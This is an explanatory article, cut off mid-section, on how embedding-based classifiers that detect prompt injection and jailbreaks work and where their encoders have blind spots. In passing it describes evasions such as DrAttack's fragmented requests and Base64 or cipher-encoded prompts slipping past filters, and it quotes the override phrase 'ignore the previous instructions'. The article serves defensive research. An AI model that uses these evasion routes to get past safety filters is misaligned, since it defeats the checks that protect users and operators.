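# Combining several embedding models in a text classifier: how redundancy reduces blind spots, and when it fails

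## How a text classifier built on embeddings works, and what a blind spot is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam, and discussion sites use them to find toxic comments. More recently, companies that build products on large language models want to use them to catch prompt injection, which is text written to override a developer's instructions to the model, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have offered moderation classifiers as online services.

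Many classifiers of this kind have two parts. The encoder, or embedding model, is a trained model that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the text's embedding. The head is a small classifier that uses the embedding to compute a score for each label. This arrangement is popular because a developer can download an encoder that somebody else trained, and then needs only a modest set of labelled examples to train a head. It is also fast. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for harmful prompts in which the encoder takes about 35 milliseconds per message and the fastest head takes about 2. It reports 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, a full language model that Meta trained for the same job.

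The weakness is easy to state. The head has nothing to go on except the embedding.

### One message, step by step

The first step is to clean up the text. The software that prepares text for bert-base-uncased, a version of Google's BERT language model, converts everything to lower case and strips the accents. In an example from Hugging Face's lesson *Normalization and pre-tokenization*, this turns "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "hello how are u?".

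Next the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, pieces that each have a number in a fixed vocabulary. Tokenizers differ in how they do this. BERT's first splits the message at spaces and punctuation into "hello", "how", "are", "u" and "?". It then breaks rarer words into smaller fragments, but these are common enough to stay whole. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documentation, a last step can add special markers. Here it adds one at the start and one at the end, so the message has seven tokens. If the developer sets a maximum length, the tokenizer discards anything beyond it.

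The encoder itself first looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. It then passes these vectors through a transformer, a neural network whose layers repeatedly adjust each token's vector based on the others, so that the vector for "are" depends on its neighbours. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) describes a small Google encoder of the same name that has 24 such layers and keeps 768 numbers per token, so seven tokens would produce seven vectors of 768 numbers each.

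Pooling turns these lists into one. The usual method is to average them:

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L) / L

where h₁ to h_L are the vectors of the L tokens. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, also tried taking the largest value in each position, or using only the vector of the opening marker, and settled on the average as their default. EmbeddingGemma averages too, then applies two learned linear maps that stretch the result to 3,072 numbers and bring it back to 768. A greeting and a two-page letter both end up as 768 numbers.

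The simplest common head is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

z = w · e + b,  p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

(In the second formula, e is the constant 2.718…, not the embedding.) A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a total of −3 gives about 0.05. The classifier flags the message if p is at least 0.25, a threshold Ahmed and colleagues chose after trying values on validation data, so it doesn't flag a greeting with a p of 0.05.

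Some heads need almost no training. The detector in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) stores the embeddings of 13,811 prompts marked unsafe in a labelled dataset and scores a new message by its similarity to the nearest of them. Only the threshold has to be fitted, using a held-out part of the same dataset.

### Who learns what, and from which text

Programmers write the clean-up rules by hand. The tokenizer's vocabulary comes from counting which character sequences occur often in a large body of text, and then stays fixed. Most of the learning happens in the encoder. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes the dominant method, which is to take a language model already trained on raw text and train it further so that the embeddings of paired texts move together and those of dissimilar texts move apart.

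The second phase of training makes a large difference. Reimers and Gurevych measured how closely the similarity of two embeddings tracked human ratings of how similar the sentences were, as a rank correlation times 100 across seven test sets. Averages of BERT's raw output vectors scored 54.8, worse than the 61.3 from GloVe, an older method that gives every word one fixed vector. After further training on about a million labelled sentence pairs, the BERT-based encoder scored 74.9.

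Training sets have grown since. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* page lists more than a billion training text pairs for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small encoder used in many detectors. EmbeddingGemma was trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens across all phases, and its pairs include billions of web page titles matched with the text of the page. More training does not improve an encoder evenly. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), which covers the successor model, reports gains on multilingual text and a modest loss on English.

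The encoder's training rewards general similarity, so it may or may not preserve a distinction that a particular filter needs. The person who trains the head had no control over that training. The head learns from a far smaller dataset. Ahmed and colleagues used 26,000 prompts, half of them harmful prompts from an Anthropic red-teaming collection and half ordinary requests. The encoder is usually frozen, meaning its weights do not change while the head learns.

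### Two ways to be wrong

A filter can let through a text that it should have flagged, or flag a harmless one. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, of which 100 should be flagged:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be flagged | 78 | 22 | 100 |
| Harmless | 8 | 892 | 900 |
| Total | 86 | 914 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of texts that should be flagged but are not, 22 / 100 = 22%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the filter flags, 8 / 900 = 0.9%. Many papers instead report recall, which is one minus the miss rate (78%), and precision, the share of flagged texts that should be flagged (78 / 86, or 91%). Accuracy is a poor guide when most texts are harmless. This filter is right 97% of the time, but a program that never flags anything would be right 90% of the time. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*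 (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2025) reports roughly the rates in the table for one of its detectors.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Reducing both requires a better head or a better encoder, and it matters a great deal which of the two is causing the errors.

### Why a better head cannot repair the encoder

Let f be all the steps from clean-up to pooling, so that f(x) is the embedding of a text x, and let h be the head together with its threshold. The classifier's output for x is h(f(x)). Suppose two different texts x and y have the same embedding, f(x) = f(y). Then h(f(x)) = h(f(y)), whatever h is. If x should be flagged and y should not, the classifier is wrong about one of them. Replacing logistic regression with a neural network can change which text is misclassified, but it cannot make the classifier right about both. A randomized head would still flag both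 texts with the same probability.

The same reasoning gives a minimum error rate. Suppose 100 incoming texts share one embedding and 30 of them should be flagged. A head can flag all of them and raise 70 false alarms, or flag none and miss 30. In general, if a share q of the texts with a given embedding should be flagged, no head can bring its error rate on those texts below the smaller of q and 1 − q. More labelled data gives a better estimate of q but doesn't lower this minimum.

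Different texts can get exactly the same embedding. In the greeting example above, the tokenizer's first step turns "Héllò hôw are ü?" and "hello how are u?" into the same string, so any encoder that uses that tokenizer gives them the same embedding. This is usually good, since both should get the same label, but a filter meant to catch disguised spellings needs the accents. Length limits have the same effect. Two of the four encoders that Galinkin and Sablotny tried accept at most 512 tokens, so they can't distinguish documents that differ only after that point.

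Clean-up can be much cruder than stripping accents. Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers*, removed line breaks and all non-English characters from their data. Their classifiers did not use a pretrained encoder, but if the same rule were applied before one, every message in Bengali script would become an empty string and get the same verdict. More often, two embeddings differ slightly, but too little for the classifier head to use the difference reliably.

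A blind spot is a kind of input that a classifier systematically gets wrong because of how its encoder represents it. Ordinary errors in the head look the same from outside but need a different fix. In those cases, the embeddings of the different classes do lie apart, but the head's boundary is in the wrong place, often because the training set had no examples of that kind of input. Adding some will move the boundary.

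Ahmed and colleagues' results include a likely case of each, though neither is clear-cut. One involves DrAttack, a jailbreak method that splits a harmful request into pieces and hides them in an innocent template. Their filter caught none of 60 such prompts at a threshold of 0.25 and all 60 at 0.03, with no false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts. If these figures are right, the embedding had kept the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts, and the threshold was too high. But the figures are somewhat doubtful, because the paper also reports that most DrAttack prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, and a threshold of 0.03 would miss those.

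The other concerns prompts in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as a string of letters and digits. The filter caught 7% of 100 such prompts when they were still encoded, and all of them after a preprocessing step decoded them into plain text. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the misses to encoded prompts looking like harmless content in the embedding space. That would make this a blind spot, and their fix was applied before the encoder, which fits that explanation. But the head was trained on red-team prompts and everyday requests, so labelled Base64 examples might also have helped. To tell a blind spot from a gap in the training data, one has to train the head on many examples of the kind it misses and see whether it still fails on new ones.

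Some evidence suggests that the choice of head matters fairly little once the encoder is fixed. Ahmed and colleagues put seven heads on the same embeddings, and six of them had recall between 92.5% and 95.9%. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), replacing the trained head with a simple measure of distance to typical examples lowered accuracy by 0.30 percentage points on two benchmarks and 1.76 on a third. That encoder had been fine-tuned for the task, so its embeddings already separated harmful text from harmless text. These results are averages, so they don't show what a better head could do on a particular kind of text.

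The argument assumes that f stays fixed. A developer with enough labelled data can train the encoder along with the head, and this often helps. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), a BERT model trained this way outperformed every combination of separate features and classifier. Such training can recover a distinction that the network used to blur. It can't recover accents that the clean-up removed or text beyond the length limit, because those never reach the network. The developer also can't train an encoder that its owner offers only as an online service with fixed weights.

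### The detectors of 2024

In 2024, two groups tried detecting attacks on language models using frozen encoders with light heads made of decision trees, and the approach became a serious option. A random forest trains many trees on random portions of the data and combines their votes. Boosted trees, best known through XGBoost, are trained one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

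Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, collected 467,057 prompts, 23.5% of them malicious, and trained logistic regression, XGBoost and random forests on embeddings from three encoders, one encoder at a time. The random forest did best with every encoder, and its best results came with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which gives 1,536 numbers per text. With that encoder, its precision and recall were about 0.87, but its AUC was only 0.764. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

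Precision and recall are probably averages over both classes, with the AUC calculated from the yes-or-no verdicts, because those numbers then fit together almost exactly. If precision and recall referred only to the malicious prompts, the AUC would be above 0.8, higher than the one reported. If the first reading, which is inferred from the arithmetic, is right, the detector missed about 44% of malicious prompts, many more than "0.87" suggests, and flagged about 4% of harmless ones.

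Galinkin and Sablotny, at the chip maker NVIDIA, worked with 17,085 prompts, 1,580 of them jailbreaks, and four encoders. Their two best random forests used an encoder from the data company Snowflake and one from NVIDIA itself, NVE5. They tried both on held-out prompts from their own collection and on two public sets:

| Test set | Snowflake: miss rate | Snowflake: false positives | NVE5: miss rate | NVE5: false positives |
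|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own test set | 21.9% | 0.9% | 23.8% | 0.9% |
| ToxicChat | 81.3% | 0.2% | 29.7% | 4.6% |
| JailbreakHub | 4.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 14.3% |

The JailbreakHub row has had the most attention. *GuardNet* (2026), for instance, cites its Snowflake result as support for light classifiers in general. But JailbreakHub comes from the same researchers' collection as most of the training prompts, so a low miss rate is unsurprising. ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, is the harder test, and the Snowflake detector missed four in five of its jailbreaks.

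The NVE5 detector missed fewer than one in three of the same jailbreaks, with the same training prompts and the same kind of head. Part of that gap exists because the NVE5 detector is stricter, as its extra false alarms show. The two encoders may also lose different information, but miss rates alone don't show whether the jailbreaks NVE5 missed were among those Snowflake missed. The proposal is to send the same text through several separately trained encoders instead of choosing one. If one encoder gives a harmful text nearly the same embedding as harmless texts, another may give it a distinct embedding that the classifier can use.

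## How tokenizers lose or break up parts of a text

The tokenizer is the earliest stage where two encoders can differ in what they lose from a text. Tokenizer dropout is the loss or breaking-up of part of a text at this stage. It is unrelated to BPE-dropout, a training method that splits words at random to make models less sensitive to how words are split.

### Four ways to cut a string

WordPiece, BERT's tokenizer, splits each word from left to right. It takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, cuts it off, and repeats with the remainder (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020, *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*). Entries that continue a word start with "##", so "johanson" may become "johan" and "##son". If the tokenizer can't cover the whole word this way, it discards the pieces it has found and replaces the word with a single "unknown" token.

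Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in a training text into a new vocabulary entry. The university course text *Chapter 42* runs this on 15 words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" five times and "widest" three times. Ignoring the end-of-word mark that the program also uses, the early merges are e + s (8 occurrences), es + t (8), l + o (7) and lo + w (7). To split a new word, the tokenizer applies its merges in the order it learned them. "Lowest", which is not among the 15 words, becomes "low" and "est". The typo "lwo" contains none of the learned pairs, so it stays as three single letters.

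WordPiece builds its vocabulary similarly but ranks each pair by count(ab) / (count(a) × count(b)), which favours pairs whose pieces rarely occur apart.

Byte-level BPE applies the same merging to bytes instead of characters. A byte has 256 possible values, and UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, uses one byte for a plain Latin letter, two for the Polish letter ą and three for a typical Chinese character. Since every text is a series of bytes, a byte-level tokenizer needs no unknown token. GPT-2 uses byte-level BPE. Google's ByT5 uses the bytes themselves without merging them, so its vocabulary has only 259 entries.

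Unigram tokenizers start with a very large list of candidate pieces and repeatedly remove those that matter least to the probability of the training text. Each remaining piece has a probability, and the tokenizer cuts a word into the pieces whose probabilities have the highest product. It can therefore cut a word differently from WordPiece even with the same vocabulary. *MaxMatch-Dropout* (Hiraoka, 2022) uses a toy vocabulary of a, b, c, d, abc and bcd, with which WordPiece always cuts "abcd" into "abc" and "d". Suppose the probabilities are 0.01 for "abc", 0.02 for "d", 0.05 for "a" and 0.01 for "bcd". Then "abc" + "d" scores 0.0002 and "a" + "bcd" scores 0.0005, so a Unigram tokenizer chooses "a" + "bcd".

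Encoders usually inherit their tokenizer from the language model they grew out of. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, list the vocabulary sizes of many popular ones:

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary entries | Encoders |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's WordPiece | 30,522 | all-MiniLM-L6-v2; BGE; Nomic; the smaller E5 and GTE models |
| T5's Unigram | 32,100 | Sentence-T5; GTR; Instructor |
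| RoBERTa's byte-level BPE | 50,265 | RoBERTa versions of SimCSE |
| Qwen's byte-level BPE | 151,643 | gte-Qwen2 |

At least 17 of the 40 encoders have a vocabulary of 30,522 entries, the same size as that of bert-base-uncased, and in all 17 the same number of entries, 23,699, passed a validity check. These encoders almost certainly share one tokenizer. A developer who adds BGE to all-MiniLM-L6-v2 gets a network that was trained differently but receives the same tokens.

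### One sentence, three tokenizers

*Chapter 42* prints what several tokenizers do to the Polish sentence "Sieci neuronowe są podstawą współczesnej sztucznej inteligencji" ("Neural networks are the basis of modern artificial intelligence"). One is a small BPE tokenizer with 500 entries, trained on Shakespeare. The others are those of GPT-2 and bert-base-uncased. These are the results for four of the seven words, without the marks for word boundaries:

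| Word | Shakespeare BPE | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuronowe (neural) | ne · ur · on · ow · e | neuron · owe | ne · uron · owe |
| są (are) | s · ą | s · byte · byte | sa |
| podstawą (basis) | po · d · st · a · w · ą | pod · st · aw · byte · byte | pods · ta · wa |
| inteligencji (intelligence) | in · te · li · g · en · c · j · i | intel · igen · c · ji | intel · igen · c · ji |
| Tokens in whole sentence | 47 | 33 | 29 |

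BERT's tokenizer produces the fewest tokens but loses the most, because it turns ą into a and lowercases the first letter of the sentence. GPT-2's tokenizer loses nothing, but it represents ą as two bytes that mean little separately. The Shakespeare tokenizer keeps ą as a separate piece, but its vocabulary has no entry for that letter, so an encoder would have no vector for it.

In the same source, GPT-2's tokenizer splits "WOW!!! That is amazing 🎉🚀 — definitely 100% true." into 18 tokens, and BERT's splits it into 14. If each word, number and punctuation mark takes one token, they account for 13 of BERT's 14, which leaves one token for both emoji. BERT's tokenizer would produce this count if it treated the two adjacent emoji as one word that isn't in its vocabulary.

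Typos also affect tokenizers differently. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (day count) mistyped as "güns ayısı". The tokenizer of multilingual BERT (mBERT) splits this into "gün", "##s", "ay" and "##ısı", while Llama 3.2's splits it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". Only mBERT's tokenizer preserves the word for "day". Both lose the word for "count" and produce "ay", Turkish for "moon".

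### Unknown tokens

WordPiece tokenizes either all of a word or none of it, so one unsupported character, even an ordinary letter, can turn the whole word into an unknown token. In a toy vocabulary that Song and colleagues use, entries match the "a", "b" and "c" of "abcd", but the whole word becomes unknown because no entry covers the final "d".

The characters that tokenizers lose in practice are mostly emoji and rare scripts. The blog post *Tokenizers in LLM* (2023) shows that bert-base-uncased replaces both 😊 and 😁 with the unknown token, so "Nice work 😊" and "Nice work 😁" have identical embeddings.

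A byte-level tokenizer keeps the two emoji distinct, since they have different bytes. But an encoder that uses one may still give both messages nearly the same vector if its training data had few emoji, because it may not have learned what those bytes mean. Adding another encoder with BERT's vocabulary doesn't help, because its tokenizer loses the same distinction.

### Clean-up

BERT's lower-casing and accent-stripping also make different texts identical. In Hugging Face's *Summary of the tokenizers*, "GPU" becomes "gp" and "##u", as "gpu" would. Lower-casing likewise turns "US" into "us". In an example from *Chapter 42*, BERT's tokenizer removes the line break and indentation from two lines of Python, even though indentation affects what a Python program does. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps both.

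More clean-up can also help. Altıntaş and colleagues tested language models on questions containing decorative Unicode characters, such as letters in circles. The model with the tokenizer of XGLM, a multilingual language model, lost 11% of its accuracy, while the 13 others lost between 51% and 61%. XGLM's tokenizer converts such characters to plain letters first. The drawback is that the model can't distinguish decorated text from plain text.

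A cased encoder, or any encoder whose tokenizer leaves the text unchanged, keeps the information that BERT's clean-up removes. The 17 encoders with BERT's vocabulary can't fill this gap for one another, because using that vocabulary means lower-casing the text. No encoder can recover what the developer's own program removes beforehand, as when Shaheer and colleagues deleted all non-English characters.

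### Fragments

Fragmentation is less drastic, because every letter is still there and the network can in principle put the word back together. In practice it often does so badly. The best evidence comes from Altıntaş and colleagues, who trained 14 language models that were identical except for their tokenizers. Each had about a billion parameters, not counting its embedding tables, and trained on about 100 billion tokens in five languages. The researchers took simple questions that most of the models answered correctly, such as the capital of France, and had native speakers rewrite them with typos, missing accents, unusual formatting and so on. They measured the relative drop in accuracy:

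drop = (accuracy on original − accuracy on altered version) / accuracy on original

A model that goes from 80% to 68% has a drop of 15%. These are the figures for five of the tokenizers on English text:

| Tokenizer | Spelling and grammar errors | Typos and other noise | LaTeX formulas | Scientific notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | 4% | 14% | 17% | 29% |
| TokenMonster | 8% | 10% | 21% | 10% |
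| mBERT | 11% | 18% | 14% | 22% |
| GPT-2 | 7% | 14% | 24% | 35% |
| Tekken | 18% | 14% | 27% | 43% |

The mBERT tokenizer had the smallest drop of the 14 on LaTeX, a typesetting language for formulas, but one of the largest on noisy text. ByT5 did best on spelling and grammar, and TokenMonster, a tokenizer with 32,000 English entries, did best in the other two columns. So tokenizers have different weaknesses, as they must for combining encoders to help. Making the model larger helped less. With Llama 3.2's tokenizer, the average drop was 26% at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 22% at seven billion.

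This support is indirect, though. The models answered multiple-choice questions and were not encoders. All 14 models lost accuracy in all four columns, and average drops don't show whether two models failed on the same questions. Real tokenizers also differ in several ways at once, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of any one design choice.

An encoder with a different vocabulary may therefore keep whole a word that another encoder fragments. But a typo that breaks a word under one subword tokenizer will often break it under another, as in the Turkish example. A byte-level model such as ByT5 differs the most, since a wrong letter changes only a byte or two. Deliberately altered text also affects classifiers with different tokenizers to different degrees.

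### Entries with little training

A tokenizer's vocabulary can contain entries that rarely appeared in the model's training text. This happens because developers often build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. If a string is common in the first collection but rare in the second, it gets an entry, but its vector stays close to its random starting value or shrinks towards zero, and the model learns little or nothing about its meaning. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", apparently a Reddit username, which has its own entry in GPT-2's vocabulary.

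Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find under-trained tokens. They ranked the tokens in a model's vocabulary by how poorly trained their vectors appeared, took the most suspicious 2%, and prompted the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as under-trained if the model still gave it a probability below 1%. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary met this criterion.

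Their results support the explanation. The medium-sized GPT-2 model had 49 confirmed under-trained tokens, while GPT-J, which reuses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, had 200. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and network were trained on the same data, had only 10, but OLMo, which reuses that tokenizer and was trained on different data, had 178. Vocabulary design also matters. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two tokenizers that share 90% of their entries and finds far fewer under-trained tokens when the remaining 10% includes multi-word entries instead of increasingly rare word fragments.

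All of these are generative language models. Chen and colleagues looked for a related problem in their 40 encoders and found 868 "sticky" tokens, which in large numbers pull the similarity between any two texts towards a fixed value. Many were special markers, unused entries or fragments of foreign words, but some were ordinary English words, so poor training can't fully explain them.

Even an encoder with the same tokenizer may help here, because the fault lies in the learned vectors, not in how the tokenizer splits text, and training differs between encoders. Among the encoders with BERT's vocabulary, the number of sticky tokens ranged from 9 to 22, and the examples Chen and colleagues print for each are mostly different, apart from recurring special markers. An encoder with another vocabulary has its own weak entries, but they are unlikely to be the same strings.

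### Text beyond the length limit

English text needs roughly 1.3 tokens per word, so a 700-word text has about 910 tokens. An encoder with a 512-token limit has room for only 510 of them, because the opening and closing markers take up two. The remaining 400 tokens, or 44% of the text, never reach the encoder. If the only sentence that should trigger the filter comes after about word 390, the filter will miss it.

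Fragmentation makes this worse. BERT's tokenizer used 29 tokens for the seven Polish words above, about 4.1 per word. If that sentence is typical, the same encoder takes in only about 120 words of Polish, so more than 80% of a 700-word text is lost.

Adding another encoder with a 512-token limit barely helps with truncation, even if its tokenizer is different. A tokenizer that uses fewer tokens per word might fit a few dozen more words. An encoder with a longer limit can cover the missing text, but it has to represent a long document in one vector. The developer can also split the text into sections and run the original encoder on each. Two sections cover 910 tokens and require one extra pass, which takes about as much compute as running a second encoder of equal size.

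### Training on random cuts

A developer can train the network to cope with unusual splits instead of adding a tokenizer. BPE-dropout does this by randomly skipping merges during training, which splits the same word in different ways. Hiraoka's MaxMatch-Dropout does the same for WordPiece by randomly ignoring vocabulary entries, so "word" might become "w", "or" and "d" one time and stay whole another. When he fine-tuned BERT classifiers this way, their scores on seven English tasks rose by 0.03 to 1.27 points.

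In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing how text is split into tokens. They fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion parameters on spelling puzzles, such as which of four words ends in "o". They then tested it on 500 questions, splitting each one in ten random ways without changing its letters.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was 94.0% with the tokenizer's usual splits and 29.8 points lower with random ones. Fine-tuning with one extra random split for every ten tokens reduced the drop to between 4.8 and 11.7 points, depending on how the program chose the splits. With one extra split for every two tokens, the drop was at most 0.6 points. Accuracy with the usual splits stayed between 92.8% and 96.2% throughout.

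Spelling puzzles probably exaggerate the problem, since the answer depends on individual letters. Steger and colleagues also tested a larger Llama model with ten worked examples and no fine-tuning. Random cuts lowered its score by 13.6 points on the puzzles but by only 2 to 7 points on six sets of ordinary questions. Detecting harmful meaning is more like answering the ordinary questions. The study did not include encoders, so the benefit for an embedding-based classifier is a guess.

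Random cuts add no computation after training, whereas another encoder has to process every message. But the developer must be able to train the network, and the method addresses only fragmentation, since training cannot recover what the tokenizer has discarded.

### Characters per token

The average number of characters per token can also show when a tokenizer is handling a text poorly. Common words get long tokens and unfamiliar strings get short ones, so this ratio is a rough measure of how familiar the text is. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses it to detect text in ciphers and other encodings. Its dataset contains about 20,000 English prompts and about 100,000 encoded versions of them. In one example, 613 characters of plain English take 128 tokens (4.8 characters per token), while an encoded version of the same length takes 294 tokens (2.1 characters per token).

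The best thresholds for the tokenizers of Qwen 3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 were between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token. Flagging every prompt below the threshold was at least 99% accurate with each tokenizer. The thresholds seem to have been chosen on the same prompts used to measure accuracy, but with only one threshold per tokenizer and so many prompts, this should make little difference.

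A bigger concern is that the ordinary prompts were all in English. With GPT-2's tokenizer, the Polish sentence above has 1.9 characters per token, and a line of Python in *Chapter 42* has 2.4. Newer tokenizers have larger vocabularies and would probably do better on both, but Zychlinski and Kainan report that the method works poorly on Chinese and Arabic. They address this by also running GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits most Chinese and Arabic characters into bytes. Each byte becomes at least one meaningless character when converted back to text separately, so the pieces have more characters in total than the original text, which identifies the script. The second tokenizer adds redundancy without a second encoder and takes almost no computing time.

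The ratio can't replace an additional encoder, because it contains no information about what a text means. An unusual text may be harmless, and a harmful text in plain English has a normal ratio. The ratio could help decide when to run another encoder, for instance only on messages that the main tokenizer breaks into very short pieces. In WordPiece, an unknown token replaces a whole word and so raises the number of characters per token, which is why developers who use it should count unknown tokens separately.

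## How an encoder gives different texts nearly the same vector

A latent blind spot occurs when a text comes through the tokenizer intact but still gets nearly the same embedding as a text that needs a different label. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) used nine encoders to compare the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with a negated version of the original. In eight encoders, the negated version was closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and in the ninth the two were equally close.

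### Cosine similarity and distance

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), u · v is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. In Cao's example, the encoder bge-base-en-v1.5 gave 0.88 for the paraphrase and 0.96 for the negation.

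To see what this means for a head, it helps to convert angles into distances. Many encoders scale every embedding to length 1, and for such vectors

|u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

Two unit-length embeddings u and v with a cosine of 0.98 lie √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2 apart. A logistic regression head with weight vector w and bias b computes w · u + b for one text and w · v + b for the other. These totals differ by w · (u − v), which can't exceed 0.2 × |w|. Suppose the head should give the harmless text a total of −2 (p = 0.12) and the harmful one a total of 2 (p = 0.88). The totals must then differ by 4, so w must have a length of at least 20.

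| Cosine similarity | Distance | Shortest w for a gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 6.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 12.6 |
| 0.98 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 0.999 | 0.04 | 89 |

Training normally discourages long weight vectors by adding a penalty proportional to |w|², called regularization, to keep the head from fitting chance patterns in its training set. The penalty is about 50 times larger for a w of length 20 than for one of length 2.8, so training often produces a smaller gap. A developer can weaken the penalty, but a long w also magnifies differences that don't matter. Any harmless rewording that moves the embedding by 0.2 in the same direction will also change the total by 4.

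Random forests have no weight vector and compare one number of the embedding at a time with a threshold, so scale alone doesn't hurt them. But if a distance of 0.2 is spread evenly over 768 numbers, each changes by only about 0.007, while a typical entry in a unit vector of that size is about 0.036.

A high cosine therefore makes two texts harder for the head to separate, but not impossible, as identical embeddings would. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) gives an example in which the task was to recognise which of 30 personas a chat model was playing from the model's internal vectors. Comparing vectors by cosine gave an AUC of about 0.77 for a Llama model, 0.56 for Qwen and 0.57 for Mistral. Logistic regression on the same vectors reached 0.97, 0.73 and 0.80. These vectors didn't come from text encoders, but a head trained on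 an encoder's embeddings can likewise find a difference that hardly affects the cosine.

### What training rewards

Contrastive training, the method that turns a language model into an encoder, works on batches of text pairs. For a text a with partner p, a common form of the loss is

loss = −log [ exp(cos(a, p)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(a, x)/τ) ]

The sum runs over p and the other texts x in the batch that are used as wrong answers, and τ is a small constant such as 0.05. The fraction is the partner's share of the sum, and the loss is 0 when that share is 1.

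Suppose the partner has a cosine of 0.80 with a, and two unrelated texts have 0.30 and 0.10. The three terms are e¹⁶, e⁶ and e², so the partner's share is above 0.9999 and training has almost nothing left to correct. If the batch also contains a negated copy of the partner with a cosine of 0.78, that copy's term is e¹⁵·⁶, the partner's share falls to 0.60, and the loss rises to 0.51. Training pushes the negation away only in this second batch.

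Whether an encoder learns to separate a sentence from its negation thus depends on how often such near-misses appear among the wrong answers it sees in training. A batch of EmbeddingGemma's pairs of web page titles and page texts will rarely contain one. Developers can add near-misses deliberately, but only for distinctions they have thought of.

The blurring is acceptable for many uses. Someone who searches for "is coffee bad for you" wants pages that argue either way, so an encoder for search should put both near the query. Cao points out that ratings in a standard similarity benchmark also mostly reflect topic. On a scale from 0 to 1, texts that are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information get 0.6. A filter for prompt injection may need to treat "ignore the previous instructions" and "do not ignore the previous instructions" as opposites, but general training does little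 to keep their vectors far apart.

### What averaging drops

Pooling loses information in a different way. According to *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026), averaging the token vectors keeps their centre but discards how they are spread around it. A text with token vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) gets the same average, (1, 1), as a text whose two token vectors are both (1, 1).

*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) argues that an average of token vectors can never hold more information about a label than the vectors themselves. Its example is word order, which averaging ignores. This overstates the loss for a transformer, because the layers have already mixed information about order and neighbouring tokens into each token's vector. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" will normally have different averages, though the difference may be small.

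The more serious problem is dilution in long texts. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) writes the embedding of a long text as a weighted average of its sentences. With plain averaging, each sentence's weight is its share of the tokens, so a 20-token sentence in a 400-token text has a weight of 5%. Take two such texts that are identical except for that sentence. Suppose the two versions of the sentence have vectors at right angles to each other and to the rest of the text, which means they are completely unrelated. If all these vectors have length 1, the cosine between the two whole texts is still

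0.95² / (0.95² + 0.05²) = 0.997

and a head would need a w of length 54 to set their totals 4 apart. In a real encoder the changed sentence also alters the token vectors around it, which may add to the difference. Splitting the text into sections helps more reliably, because it raises the sentence's share.

A long sentence can also keep nearly the same vector when its meaning changes. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a 44-word sentence about Fulbright grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity in SONAR, a sentence encoder, is 0.96. When one of them is negated, it is 0.98.

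*Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) broke the token vectors of an all-MiniLM-L6 encoder into recurring components and found that a few of them dominate the pooled average. A difference between two texts that depends on the weaker components will barely change their cosine similarity.

### Crowding

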